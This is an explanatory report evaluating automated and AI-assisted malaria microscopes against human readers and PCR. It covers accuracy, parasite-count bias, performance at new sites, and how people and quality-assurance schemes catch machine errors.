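Horning and colleagues gave EasyScan GO the same type of WHO examination in 2021. It correctly judged whether parasites were present on 33 of 35 slides (94%) and counted 10 of 20 infections to within 25% of the true count, both WHO level 1 scores. Its two errors in detecting parasites were missed infections of 112 and 175 parasites per µL. Its species score was 83%, which is level 2, so its overall grade was also level 2. The species score includes credit for the 20 negative slides, which had no species to name. On the 15 positive slides, the device named the species correctly nine times (60%).

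EasyScan GO did much better than the device of 2012, but its examination was small and in some respects easier than WHO's design. One fewer correct count would have put it at level 2 for counting, and the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 30% to 70%. Most of the infections with species other than *P. falciparum* had more than 1,000 parasites per µL, while WHO's design calls for 80–200. The set also had one mixed infection instead of four, and Horning and colleagues think a standard set would probably have lowered the species grade to level 3. The device averaged 54 minutes per slide, while human candidates get ten.

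The London trial used hospital patients instead of archive slides. *Evaluation of an automated microscope using machine learning* covers 1,202 travellers, of whom 113 had malaria according to expert microscopy. EasyScan GO detected 99 of the 113 cases (88%) but also called 122 of the other 1,089 travellers positive (a specificity of 89%), so more than half of its positive results were wrong. Measured against PCR, the device was about as sensitive as the microscopists but less specific (89% compared with 100%).

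EasyScan GO gave positive results for a few PCR-confirmed infections that the microscopists missed. The London team doubts that it detected the parasites, because it reported far more of them than the PCR results suggested. It had probably counted artefacts in people who happened to be infected, as the Autoscope may have done in Peru. Its most striking miss was a patient with about 35,000 parasites per µL. The parasites seemed to have lost their cytoplasm, possibly because the patient had already taken treatment, and the software may not have recognised what was left.

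UCLH (2023), the hospital trust where the study took place, announced an "88% accuracy rate", but that figure is the sensitivity. EasyScan GO was right 89% of the time, while a program that called every sample negative would have been right 91% of the time because few of the travellers had malaria. Roxanne Rees-Channer, the study's first author, more cautiously called the result "a promising datapoint rather than a decisive proof of fitness".

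### miLab against PCR

A trial of miLab in Ethiopia and Ghana, first published in 2024, shows how much the result depends on which infections count. Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, reissued its main figures in November 2026 after finding errors in the original table. They left out infections below 20 parasites per µL and gave separate sensitivities for all infections above 20 and for those above 200. Subtracting one group from the other gives the results for light infections in Ghana:

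| Parasites per µL by PCR | Infections | miLab found | Expert microscopy found | Rapid test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–200 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 8 (12%) | 37 (55%) |
| Over 200 | 185 | 169 (91%) | 155 (84%) | 175 (95%) |

miLab found more infections than expert microscopists in both groups. It also called 22 of 589 uninfected people positive, against 9 for the experts, but false alarms at that rate are too rare to explain its lead. The rapid test found more infections than either, with 12 false positives. In Ethiopia, miLab found 96% of *P. falciparum* infections above 20 parasites per µL and the health centre's own microscopists found 78%. But miLab wrongly reported *P. falciparum* in 23 of 164 uninfected people, and the microscopists in only one.

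Addae and colleagues ran the most informative comparison so far, because they tested a machine (miLab), two routine readers and expert-checked microscopy on the same 300 patients. The patients had fever and came to one of three health facilities in Ghana's Ashanti region between August 2024 and June 2025. Staff there made the films and sent them with a tube of blood to a university laboratory, which stained the films, ran miLab and did the PCR. Nobody reading one test knew the results of the others. PCR found *P. falciparum* in 104 patients.

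| Method | Infections found (of 104) | Sensitivity | False positives (of 196) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miLab | 98 | 94.2% | 2 | 99.0% |
| Routine reader 1 | 91 | 87.5% | 0 | 100% |
| Routine reader 2 | 62 | 59.6% | 6 | 96.9% |
| Microscopy after expert adjudication | 89 | 85.6% | 4 | 98.0% |

The gap in sensitivity between the two routine readers is four times the gap between miLab and the better one, reader 1, so miLab's advantage over a human depends on the reader. By switching to miLab, a clinic that employs reader 2 would find about 50% more infections. A clinic with reader 1 would find seven more in every 104, or possibly none, since the confidence intervals for those two sensitivities overlap.

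The adjudicated result was slightly worse than reader 1's alone. The two routine readers agreed that parasites were present on 61 slides, and an expert decided the cases where they disagreed. Since reader 1 had no false positives, the four false positives in the adjudicated result must be samples that only reader 2 called positive and the expert confirmed. Either the expert made the same mistake as reader 2, or PCR missed four real infections. In a small pilot with 11 infections, two WHO-certified readers found eight and nine of them, while miLab and a routine reader found all 11.

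Human readers had seen parasites in all six patients whose infections miLab missed. Addae and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to infections that PCR can detect and microscopes can't, but they also list the densities that microscopists measured in the six patients, which ranged from 64 to 12,760 parasites per µL. miLab therefore found all 15 infections that adjudicated microscopy missed, and the two methods together missed none. If both methods were equally likely to miss an infection, chance would split 21 misses at least as unevenly as 15 to 6 about 8% of the time, so miLab's lead over adjudicated microscopy is likely but not certain. Addae and colleagues also cite 19 disagreements between miLab and microscopy, but these are the disagreements between microscopy and PCR.

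The trial report does not make clear whether people reviewed miLab's images before anyone recorded its results. According to the methods section, expert microscopists using miLab's viewing program provide the reference for confirming its results. According to the discussion, the operator only loads the slide and calibrates the device, and has little opportunity to correct it. If experts did check the images, 94.2% and 99.0% are the scores of a machine and an expert working together, and comparing them with an unaided routine reader's scores is unfair. Such checks could make a large difference. In the Sudanese trial, which Addae and colleagues cite, agreement between miLab and expert microscopy rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.97 after operators corrected the results.

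The conditions may also have favoured the machine. miLab made its own films from tubes of blood in a university laboratory, and the only malaria species in the samples was *P. falciparum*. Three-quarters of the patients were 15 or older, although young children account for most malaria deaths. These conditions don't undermine the comparison between miLab and the readers in the same laboratory, but a rural clinic might not get the same result.

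### Right diagnosis, wrong count

Addae and colleagues compared parasite densities for 59 infections that both miLab and the microscopists had found. miLab's densities were lower by an average of 0.57 on the log10 scale, a factor of about 3.7. The limits of agreement ran from −0.38 to 1.53, so for an individual patient miLab's density could be anything from about 2.4 times the microscopists' figure to one thirty-fourth of it.

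A density 3.7 times too low is 73% too low, far outside WHO's 25% band, although Addae and colleagues call the bias "slight" and say it is within the margins of WHO's quality framework. If the differences follow a bell curve, the limits of agreement imply a standard deviation of about 0.49. Only about 10% of miLab's densities would then fall within 25% of the microscopists', and WHO's lowest grade covers anything below 30%.

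The study also used a looser limit of its own, ±0.6 on the log scale, or a factor of four either way. About half of the densities (31 of 59) fell within it. The limit comes from a comparison of two laboratory kits for measuring HIV in blood, and the paper does not explain why it should suit malaria parasites.

A constant bias would be easy to fix by multiplying every result by 3.7. This would help much less than it seems, because the scatter would remain:

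| miLab densities | Average bias | Range of ratios to microscopy (about 95%) | Estimated share within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3.7 times too low | 0.03–2.4 | 10% |
| Multiplied by 3.7 | None | 0.11–9.0 | 18% |

The scatter would have to shrink to about a third of its present size for half the counts to fall within 25%. Chance explains little of this scatter, because at miLab's median density of roughly 2,900 parasites per µL, a scan of 200,000 red cells should include about 115 infected ones, which gives a chance error of only about 9%.

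The correction factor also varies from place to place. Addae and colleagues cite a bias of 0.359 for miLab in Sudan, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3. A device corrected for Ghana would therefore have given readings about 1.6 times too high in Sudan. Even in Ghana, the factor depended on the human count used for comparison. It was 3.7 against adjudicated microscopy, 3.0 against reader 1 and 2.6 against reader 2.

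Some of the scatter must come from the microscopists. The two routine readers' densities differed enough that an expert had to settle 43 of the 61 (70%) under the Obare rule, almost twice the highest rate that chance alone produced in simulations by Dhorda and colleagues. Each final density was also either an average of two readings or the result of an expert's review, while WHO's examination uses the combined readings of 12 experts. The 10% is therefore not an examination score, and miLab might do better against a more reliable reference.

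Part of the bias could also come from the microscopists' assumption that every patient had 8,000 white cells per µL. If the Ghanaian patients had as few white cells as the travellers in London, miLab's shortfall would shrink from 3.7-fold to 2.5-fold. But thick films lose parasites during staining, which should have made miLab read higher than the microscopists, so the software probably overlooks many infected cells.

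Software can miss most infected cells and still diagnose nearly everyone correctly. At 10,000 parasites per µL, a scan of 200,000 red cells contains about 400 infected cells. If the software detects only a quarter of them, it still finds about 100, enough to call the sample positive, but it reports a density of 2,500 per µL. The missed cells would change the diagnosis only in light infections.

Addae and colleagues argue that the bias is unlikely to affect treatment. That is reasonable for most patients, since a doctor who treats any confirmed infection needs only a positive result. It is less reasonable for severe cases. The paper's threshold for severe cases is 100,000 parasites per µL, and a patient at that level would have a reading of about 27,000 on miLab. Drug trials compare a patient's density from one day to the next, so a constant bias would cancel out, but the scatter would not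 unless its cause stayed the same in each patient.

In London, only 6 of 18 EasyScan GO densities between 200 and 2,000 per µL (33%) were within 25% of the microscopist's count, compared with 23% in the 11-country study by Das and colleagues. The London errors were partly due to the device assuming 8,000 white cells per µL, while the microscopist used each patient's measured number. When the London team recalculated the device's results with the measured numbers, the share within 25% rose to 50%. This correction works because it varies by patient, but it requires a blood count, which many clinics can't do.

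### Pooling the studies

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Malaria Diagnostic* (Faratisha, Yunita and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies published between 2018 and 2025, including the trials in Peru and London and the WHO slide test. The pooled sensitivity was 89.2% (95% confidence interval 83.7 to 93.1) and specificity was 89.7% (81.2 to 94.6). The abstract gives an overall sensitivity of 87.7% and specificity of 91.4%, but these are the figures for the nine comparisons with microscopy.

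The total of 6,754 patients is too high because it counts the 55 slides of the WHO examination as patients. It also includes 189 people from a trial of a smartphone program and 190 from the miLab trial in Sudan, who may be largely the same people, since both trials recruited in the same two places near Khartoum.

Faratisha and colleagues rated three of the ten studies as having a high risk of bias in patient selection, because those studies used stored images, older records or special groups such as travellers. Two more did not describe how they recruited patients. Four of the ten did not report whether the people running the automated test knew the reference result. This matters most for devices that let an operator correct the machine's result, because an operator who knows the reference result is likely to make corrections that agree with it.

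The pooled figures also combine ten studies of smartphone programs and self-contained machines, some judged on whole slides and others on fragments of images. Sensitivity was slightly higher against PCR (90.7%) than against microscopy (87.7%). In a single set of patients, it would be expected to be lower against PCR, which also detects infections that are hard to see under a microscope. The four studies with PCR results probably differed because they had different patients and exclusions, such as the cut-off of 20 parasites per µL that Ewnetu and colleagues used.

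Faratisha and colleagues' data can't support their conclusions that AI is more accurate than PCR and that it performs at WHO level 2. PCR was the reference standard in their analysis, so it scored 100% by definition. The WHO grade comes from a fixed set of slides with light infections, so it can't be compared directly with a sensitivity pooled from hospital patients, many of whom had heavy infections. The analysis also doesn't pool human readers' results on the same samples, so it can't show whether a machine would do better than a health ministry's present staff.

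The only new patient trials of automated microscopes in 2026 seem to be the Ghanaian trial and a Spanish laboratory's evaluation, *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*. Much of the other work tests software on stored images. In August, *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* reported a sensitivity of 97% on a public collection of 27,558 images of single red cells. The researchers split the collection by image, so cells from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

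Accuracy on single cells is also a poor predictor of accuracy on patients. In a person without malaria, software that wrongly flagged 1% of healthy cells as infected would count 2,000 parasites among the 200,000 red cells that miLab scans and report 50,000 parasites per µL.

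## Can an automated microscope be moved to a new site without retraining?

An automated microscope moved to a new site usually still finds most infections, but it may report malaria in many uninfected people. When Das and colleagues ran one unchanged program in 11 countries, it correctly classified 85% of uninfected patients as negative at sites that made good slides, but only 52% at the others. Local adjustments can restore much of the lost accuracy, so whether the microscope can be moved without retraining depends partly on which adjustments count as retraining.

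### What "no retraining" could mean

"Without retraining" could mean without changing the model (the neural network that separates parasites from artefacts), adjusting the threshold for calling a slide positive, changing how a clinic makes its slides, or instructing local staff. Different field studies have skipped different steps. In *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*, Yu, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) tested Malaria Screener, an Android app that analyses photographs taken through an ordinary microscope, at the same two Sudanese hospitals where Abdel Hamid and colleagues tested miLab.

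| Field test | Model | Threshold | Slides | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyScan GO, 11 countries | Unchanged | Unchanged | Made by hand, to a common protocol | Training at each site |
| Malaria Screener, Sudan | Unchanged | Reset at one hospital, then used at the other | Made by hand | One short online session |
| miLab, Sudan | Unchanged | Unchanged | Made by the machine | Online training |

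Staff need little instruction to run any of these devices, but they need more to judge the results. In the miLab trial, operators raised specificity from 67% to 96% by reviewing the suspected parasites, which someone who had only learned to load a cartridge could not do.

### One program in 11 countries

Das and colleagues ran the most thorough test of an unchanged model and threshold. In 2018 and 2019 they collected 2,250 slides in Burkina Faso, Kenya, the Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Nepal, Thailand and Brazil. The patients had a current or recent fever, and none had severe malaria. The developers had used no slides from these sites to train or tune the software, and had fixed the threshold in advance, aiming for 90% specificity.

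Two expert microscopists at each site read every slide independently, and a tie-breaker settled disagreements. They found parasites on 969 slides. Compared with their readings, EasyScan GO had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 75.6%, so it reported malaria in about one in four uninfected patients. It detected 57% of infections below 200 parasites per µL, 90% of those between 200 and 2,000, and at least 95% of heavier infections. The same software version had produced no false positives on the 20 parasite-free slides in the WHO examination set that Horning and colleagues used.

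The difference was largely due to the slides. An expert in Bangkok graded a random sample from each site for staining, thickness and artefacts, and the team then divided the sites into two groups.

| | Sites with better slides | Sites with poorer slides |
|---|---|---|
| Number of slides | 1,478 | 705 |
| Sensitivity | 89.1% | 94.2% |
| Specificity | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| Densities within 25% of the experts' count | 27% | 17% |

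The sites with poorer slides accounted for 28% of the uninfected patients but 56% of the false positives. Specificity was below the 90% target even at the sites with better slides.

Sensitivity was higher where the slides were worse. Das and colleagues explain that artefacts can push an infected slide over the threshold even when the software has missed the parasites. The correction for lucky hits used earlier for the Autoscope supports this. After correction, the estimated share of infections that the software really detected is about 87% at the sites with better slides and 89% at the others. For infections below 200 parasites per µL, the same correction lowers sensitivity from 57% to about 43%. Artefacts may also have improved the identification of *P. vivax*, because some resemble the later parasite stages that the software uses to identify that species.

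Das and colleagues write that expert microscopists read the poor slides accurately, but their study can't fully test this because the experts were the reference standard. The Peruvian trial gives better evidence because it used PCR. On slides from Santa Clara, where many films held too little blood, the experts had far fewer false positives than the Autoscope.

Poor slides also make human readers less accurate. Skilled readers seem to miss parasites on them, whereas EasyScan GO reports parasites that aren't there. In Siaya, experts who re-read the clinic-stained slides missed many infections but reported few false positives.

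Although all 11 sites followed written procedures and had outside checks on their slides, nearly a third of the slides came from sites in the poorer group. Das and colleagues did not test the device in routine use, where slides are probably worse.

### Why a little extra dirt matters so much

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software wrongly counts an average of 10 objects per slide as parasites on uninfected slides from the developer's own sites, and that it calls a slide positive at a count of 15 or more. About 8% of uninfected slides will reach 15 by chance, so specificity is 92%. At a new clinic the stain leaves more deposit, and the average rises to 15. More than half of uninfected slides now test positive.

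| Invented clinic | False objects per slide | Slide is positive at | Specificity | Sensitivity for a light infection that adds 8 detected parasites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | 10 | 15 | 92% | 79% |
| New site, old threshold | 15 | 15 | 47% | 97% |
| New site, new threshold | 15 | 21 | 92% | 69% |

With the old threshold, the device has higher sensitivity but much lower specificity at the new site, the same pattern that Das and colleagues found. Raising the threshold to 21 restores the specificity, but the device then misses more light infections than it did at the developer's site.

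The example treats all slides from one clinic as equally dirty, but real slides vary. In *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022), who belong to the group that designed EasyScan GO's algorithms, show why this variation matters more than the average. Let μ be the average number of false objects per µL of blood on slides without parasites, and σ the standard deviation between slides. If the numbers follow a bell curve, a threshold of μ + 1.65σ gives a specificity of 95%.

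The hardest infection to detect is one on an unusually clean slide, with only μ − 1.65σ false objects. Real parasites must then make up the whole distance to the threshold, which is 3.3σ. If the software finds a share s of the parasites, the lightest infection it can reliably detect is about:

L = 3.3σ ÷ s

The detection limit depends on how much false positives vary from slide to slide, not on their average. A clinic whose slides are all equally dirty needs a higher threshold but loses little else. Where slides range from clean to very dirty, the software can reliably detect only heavier infections. If it finds 80% of parasites and the standard deviation of false positives across slides (σ) is 20 per µL, it can reliably detect infections of about 83 parasites per µL. If σ is 60, the limit rises to about 248, well above the 100 or so that Delahunt and his co-authors take as the requirement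 for malaria microscopy.

### Domain shift in newer software

A model's accuracy falls when the images it is used on differ from those it was trained on, a problem machine-learning researchers call domain shift. Differences in stain, lighting, lenses and cameras can all cause it. In *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024) showed that photographs from two sites differed enough for a trained network to identify the site correctly 95% of the time.

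A parasite detector trained on 665 thin-film photographs from a public collection classified 89% of images correctly for new patients from the same collection, compared with 66% at Hospital A, 84% at Hospital B and 81% at Hospital C. The Hospital A result varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Accuracy on single cells fell only from 99.1% on the public collection to 97.9% at Hospital A, because nearly all cells are healthy, but the share of infected cells that the detector found fell from 80% to 39%.

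Domain shift can also make software miss infections. EasyScan GO reported too many parasites at sites with dirty slides, but Guillon's detector gave lower confidence scores at Hospital A, and many real parasites no longer reached its fixed cut-off. A clinic therefore can't assume that a device at a new site will overcount parasites rather than miss them.

In *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis*, Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2025) cite that earlier fall of over 20 points and try to prevent it with continual learning, in which a model learns from one site after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They compared several methods on images from five sites. A detector trained only at the first site averaged 66% accuracy across all five. The best method reached 82%, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 65%. It kept up to 125 old images per site, the ones the detector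 had been least sure about, and mixed them into each new round of training. The test images came from only 85 patients, with four from one site and five from another.

In *MORPHA*, Igwezeke, Ugwuishiwu and colleagues (2026) tested a more drastic change, from one kind of film to another. They trained a network on about 19,300 pictures of single cells from thin films and tested it on 2,432 photographs of whole microscope fields from Uganda, mostly of thick films. The network's F1 score, which reaches 1 only if it flags every positive image and no negative ones, fell from 0.974 to 0.578.

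The team then penalised the network during training for calling a cell infected when its brightness was unlike that of typical parasites. This raised F1 on the Ugandan images to 0.699, but two standard techniques for discouraging overconfidence did better, at 0.757 and 0.740. The team also chose the strength of the penalty using results on the Ugandan images, which inflates the method's score. A separate detector, trained to locate parasites on thin films, made 375 detections on the Ugandan photographs, and only 2 matched any of the 14,409 labelled objects.

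No clinic would use a thin-film program to read thick films, so these figures are little help in predicting how well EasyScan GO would work if moved from one thick-film laboratory to another. They do show that a high score on a public collection of thin-film cells is no evidence that software will work on the films most clinics use for diagnosis. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Malaria I*, cite a study in which recent detectors lost over 80% of their performance between collections, although differences in how the collections label cells may explain some of that loss.

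### From images to patients

Guillon's results for single images don't directly apply to patients, because a patient's diagnosis depends on many images. The detectors call an image positive if they flag a single cell, and each image contains only 200–400 red cells. With a specificity of 65% per image, and if errors were independent, ten images from an uninfected patient would all be negative about 1% of the time. A usable device would have to classify some patients as negative despite a few flagged images, and it would then miss some light infections.

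Pooling results across patients can also hide missed infections. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning imagine one patient with 50,000 parasites per µL and three with 300 each. Software that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others detects 98% of the parasites but only 25% of the infected patients.

Models are less accurate on new patients even without a change of site. *EMFE* (2026) cites two studies that measured accuracy when the training and test sets could include cells from the same patient, and again when patients were kept separate. Separating patients lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 95.9% in one study and from 96.9% to 78.0% in the other. Both of Guillon's studies kept patients separate, so their losses between hospitals are in addition to this effect.

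There is less patient-level evidence about unchanged software. Yu and colleagues ran PlasmodiumVF-Net, a program trained and calibrated in Bangladesh, on images from 189 Sudanese patients. It classified 83% of them correctly, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 79%. In Bangladesh, it had classified 97% of patients correctly. In the Sudanese images, it found all 51 infections above 10,000 parasites per µL but only 31 of 40 between 1,000 and 10,000. These figures are close to those for EasyScan GO and suggest that a good program keeps most of its accuracy at a new site but no longer matches an expert.

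### What the remedies cost

Training on slides from more sites should make software less sensitive to any one laboratory's stain. The Autoscope was trained on about 150 thick films, all of high quality, and Torres and colleagues think this partly explains its trouble in Santa Clara. But EasyScan GO was trained on more than 500 slides from 12 countries and still did badly at the sites with poorer slides. Das and colleagues expect more slides to help only "slowly and expensively", since experts have to label the parasites.

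Retraining on images from the new site works faster. In the 2024 study, Guillon and colleagues added images from Hospital A to the training set, and accuracy there rose from 66% to 92%. About 200 images gave most of the gain. Accuracy at Hospital B did not change, so each hospital may need its own images and someone to mark the infected cells.

A clinic can reset the device's threshold using only slides from uninfected people, without anyone marking cells. But a threshold set from a small batch is unreliable. If 18 of 20 uninfected slides fall at or below it, the device's true specificity could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. With 90 of 100 slides, the range narrows to about 82–94%. Where malaria is common, the clinic would also need PCR or an expert to confirm that the slides are negative. It would have to reset the threshold again when the stain changed, and most clinics in Siaya had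 recently run out of stain.

The rule for turning suspected parasites into a diagnosis also affects how well an automated microscope works at a new site. Yu and colleagues set Malaria Screener's threshold on slides from one of two Sudanese hospitals and then used it at the other, where the app found all 40 *P. falciparum* infections but misclassified 22 of 45 uninfected patients as positive. The app had been averaging its confidence in each suspected parasite, so a patient with three specks that closely resembled parasites could score as high as one with 300 parasites. When the team counted suspected parasites instead, without changing the network, specificity on the same images rose from 51% to 91% and sensitivity fell from 100% to 92.5%. They tried the new rule after seeing the first results, so 91% may be optimistic.

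EasyScan GO can warn that a slide looks poor, and a clinic could then discard the result, but the patient would need a new slide or a human reader. If a clinic with 40 patients a day rejected a third of its slides, a person would have to read about 13, and the clinic may have bought the machine because it had nobody to do that. In Santa Clara, requiring the Autoscope's minimum of 600 white cells would have excluded 61% of slides. Torres and colleagues suggest that the device should instead keep scanning until it has covered enough blood. That would help with thin films but not with dirty ones.

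Software also needs a reliable way to recognise a slide it can't read, and its own confidence is a poor guide. In *MORPHA*, the network was on average 95% confident about the Ugandan images, even though it performed so badly on them. EasyScan GO takes a more promising approach and judges a slide by the characteristics of its artefacts. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning object to the idea of a "poor" slide, because clinicians routinely read dirty slides on which software fails. Asking clinics for cleaner slides is therefore partly asking them to make up for a weakness in the software.

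**Machines that make their own slides.** miLab avoids the clinic's stain altogether. Its specificity against PCR has nevertheless varied widely from place to place:

| miLab trial | False positives among uninfected people | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, unaided | 26 of 78 | 67% |
| Ethiopia (*P. falciparum* only) | 23 of 164 | 86% |
| Ghana, Ewnetu and colleagues | 22 of 589 | 96% |
| Ghana, Addae and colleagues | 2 of 196 | 99% |

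The original report of the Ethiopian and Ghanaian trial, *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax*, gives only a combined specificity of 94.0% for *P. falciparum*, which hides the difference between the two countries. The table cannot isolate the effect of location, because the software may have improved since the Sudanese trial in 2020 and experts may have checked the images in the last trial. Still, results have clearly varied despite uniform staining.

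miLab's small margin for error may be one reason. In their own clinical evaluation, Bae and colleagues called a slide positive if the software flagged more than one red cell. If a scan of 200,000 healthy cells yields 0.5 false detections on average, that rule gives a specificity of 91%, but at an average of 1.5, specificity drops to 56%. A slightly different batch of cartridges or differences in the patients' blood could add that one extra false detection per scan.

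A device that makes slides automatically uses a cartridge for each test, and a clinic that runs out of cartridges cannot use its ordinary stain instead. The device weighs about 11 kg, and a clinic that uses it gives up the thick film.

### Are people easier to move?

An expert microscopist adapts to a new clinic without anyone collecting a batch of slides for retraining. Torres and colleagues describe how a microscopist notices a change in a slide's overall colour, picks out the better parts of a film and may know which technician made it. They think building so much local knowledge into software is impractical.

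But most clinics do not have an expert. In hospitals in Kano State, Nigeria, routine readers found 41 of 44 infections but called 96 of 167 uninfected slides positive, according to *Quality of inpatient test-and-treat malaria case-management in public and private hospitals*. Their specificity of 42.5% was lower than EasyScan GO's specificity at the sites with poorer slides. At two facilities in Mossendjo, in the Republic of the Congo, *Quality Control of Microscopic Diagnosis of Malaria in Healthcare Facilities* reports that routine readers found 49.5% and 32.9% of infections, with specificities of 89% and 79%. These slides and patients differed from those in the EasyScan GO study, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a machine that performs worse than experts at a new site could still match the staff who work there.

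The performance of rapid tests also varies by location. Most detect a protein that some *P. falciparum* parasites no longer make. These parasites are common around Gondar in Ethiopia, where miLab detected 51 of 52 infections with them at densities above 20 parasites per µL.

An automated microscope needs a local check at each new site and again whenever the stain, cartridges or software change. The adjustment stays with the clinic when staff leave, whereas every new human reader needs a course and regular practice, and the clinic loses that training when the reader leaves. For a device that reads a clinic's own slides, a reasonable minimum check would be about 100 slides from patients known to be uninfected, plus slides from as many light infections as the clinic can find, before anyone treats a patient on its results.

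## Who catches the machine's errors?

A local check shows roughly how often an automated microscope will be wrong, but not which patients will get the wrong result. People still have to find those errors. Staff who look at the software's pictures of suspected parasites can remove most false positives, but they seldom find missed infections because they usually review only the samples the software marked as suspicious. When a run fails, someone has to test the patient another way.

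### An expert behind the machine

Spain's national malaria laboratory ran miLab on 400 blood samples from travellers and migrants between 2021 and 2024. Its report, *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, concludes that miLab is as sensitive as conventional microscopy "but without the need for expert microscopists". The results don't support the claim that experts aren't needed.

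| miLab's result | Samples | Infected according to PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 156 | 153 |
| Negative | 131 | 94 |
| Review needed | 63 | 38 |
| Error or incomplete run | 50 | 44 |

An expert microscopist examined the 63 "review needed" samples and called 26 positive and 37 negative. PCR confirmed all 26 positives but also found parasite DNA in 12 of the 37 negatives. The team left the 50 failed runs out of the accuracy figures. Including those runs, 113 of the 400 samples (28%) needed a person or another test.

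After the expert's review, miLab had a sensitivity of 62.8% against PCR and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 62.1% and 100% for manual microscopy. Both sensitivities are low mainly because many of the infections were too light to see, and 90 of the 106 that miLab missed were also negative by manual microscopy. The microscopist read only thin films, so searching thick films would probably have found more infections.

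Without the expert, miLab's accuracy would have depended on how the laboratory classified the 63 uncertain samples. Calling them all positive would have given a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of only 57%. Calling them all negative would have kept specificity at 95% but lowered sensitivity to 54%. A clinic with no expert could instead send these patients for a rapid test, but their diagnoses would then depend on that test.

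If each failed run on an infected sample counts as a missed infection, miLab's sensitivity falls to 54%. Manual microscopy's falls only to 60% by the same count, because the microscopist gave up on only 10 samples, whose red cells had burst. The microscopist could read 43 of the 50 samples on which miLab failed. The Spanish team suspects that transport, which took about two to five days, caused many of the failures, and a clinic that tests fresh blood should have fewer.

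Exclusions also affect miLab's results from Malawi. Bae and colleagues enrolled 555 feverish patients but left out 67 whose comparison tests disagreed. Among the remaining 488, miLab agreed with those tests for 95% of positives and 91% of negatives. The excluded patients were probably among the hardest to diagnose, so a clinic would most want a reliable second opinion on them.

### What a reviewer can correct

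The Sudanese trial is the clearest test of human review, because Abdel Hamid and colleagues report miLab's results before and after it. The operators' review cut false positives from 26 to 3 and raised kappa against expert microscopy from 0.65 to 0.97. Missed infections rose from 10 to 11, because the operators rejected one real infection and never reviewed the 10 infected patients whom miLab had called negative.

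After review, miLab and its operators had found 101 of 112 infections, with three false positives. The expert microscopists, working without the machine, found 100, with no false positives. Review brought the machine level with the experts but no further. The task was also fairly easy, since every patient with visible parasites had at least 351 per µL. Abdel Hamid and colleagues say little about how skilled the operators were.

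Reviewing only the positive results can't help a patient like the one in Ghana whose heavy infection miLab missed. Checking a random sample of negatives finds such errors slowly. Suppose a machine has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a tenth of patients are infected. Of every 1,000 patients, 865 will test negative, and 10 of those will have malaria. If an expert rechecks 50 of the negatives, the chance that they include even one missed infection is only about 45%.

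von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues (2026), who review studies from many fields in *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories*, suggest that people should also check borderline negatives. This would find infections that fell just short of the noise threshold. It would not find infections whose parasites the software had classified as healthy cells or artefacts with high confidence.

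### Errors that repeat

The usual remedy for a reader's mistake is another reader, and it works best when the readers' errors are independent. If each of three independent readers wrongly calls 10% of negative slides positive, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them make the mistake on the same slide:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of negative slides. Software that makes the same mistakes on every pass is still wrong on 10% after three passes, and adding more passes does not lower that rate.

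Real readers fall between these two cases, because a bad slide can mislead all of them. If 5% of negative slides carry a stain deposit that every reader mistakes for a parasite, and the rest of each reader's 10% error rate is independent, the majority would be wrong on 5.8% of negative slides. In Siaya, the two experts who read the same clinic-stained slides mostly agreed, partly because they made some of the same mistakes.

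Software does not always repeat its errors either. A second scan can correct an error caused by an unlucky patch of film, but not one the network has learned. In the Spanish evaluation, miLab labelled six *P. falciparum* infections as *P. vivax*, mostly because it misidentified gametocytes, the sexual stage of the parasite. All six came from 2021, when the laboratory was using the first version of the device, and later versions did not repeat the mistake.

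Because every clinic runs the same program, a single software update can remove a fault everywhere, which no training course can do for readers.

### Checks for readers and checks for machines

WHO's programme for human readers has two main outside checks. In blinded rechecking, an expert re-reads some of a clinic's routine slides without knowing the clinic's results. In panel testing, a reference laboratory sends out slides whose contents it already knows. The Royal Centre for Disease Control's *Guideline for National External Quality Assessment Scheme for Malaria Diagnosis* (2025) sets out a scheme for Bhutan that uses both. Rechecking shows how well a clinic performs in routine work, but it needs a fair number of slides. If a reader is wrong on 10% of slides, an expert who rechecks 10 of them has a 35% chance of finding no error. With 30 slides, that chance falls to 4%.

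Both checks can be adapted to machines, with some changes:

| Check | Human reader | Automated microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of known samples | Repeat regularly, because skill fades, and change the slides, because readers remember them | Repeat before first use and after every update; the samples can stay the same if developers never train on them |
| Blinded rechecking | Include positive and negative slides | Include negatives, since staff may already review the positives |
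| Records | Each reader's training and grade | Software version, settings and number of failed runs |
| Local check | Test each new batch of stain on a known positive slide | Test local uninfected and lightly infected samples when the stain, cartridges or software change |

Reusing a panel is useful for testing machines because a laboratory can run a new software version on saved images, and an expert then needs to look only at the slides whose results changed. Developers must not have access to the panel, however. Von Bahr and colleagues warn that accuracy looks better than it is when developers set a threshold on the same slides they later use for the test.

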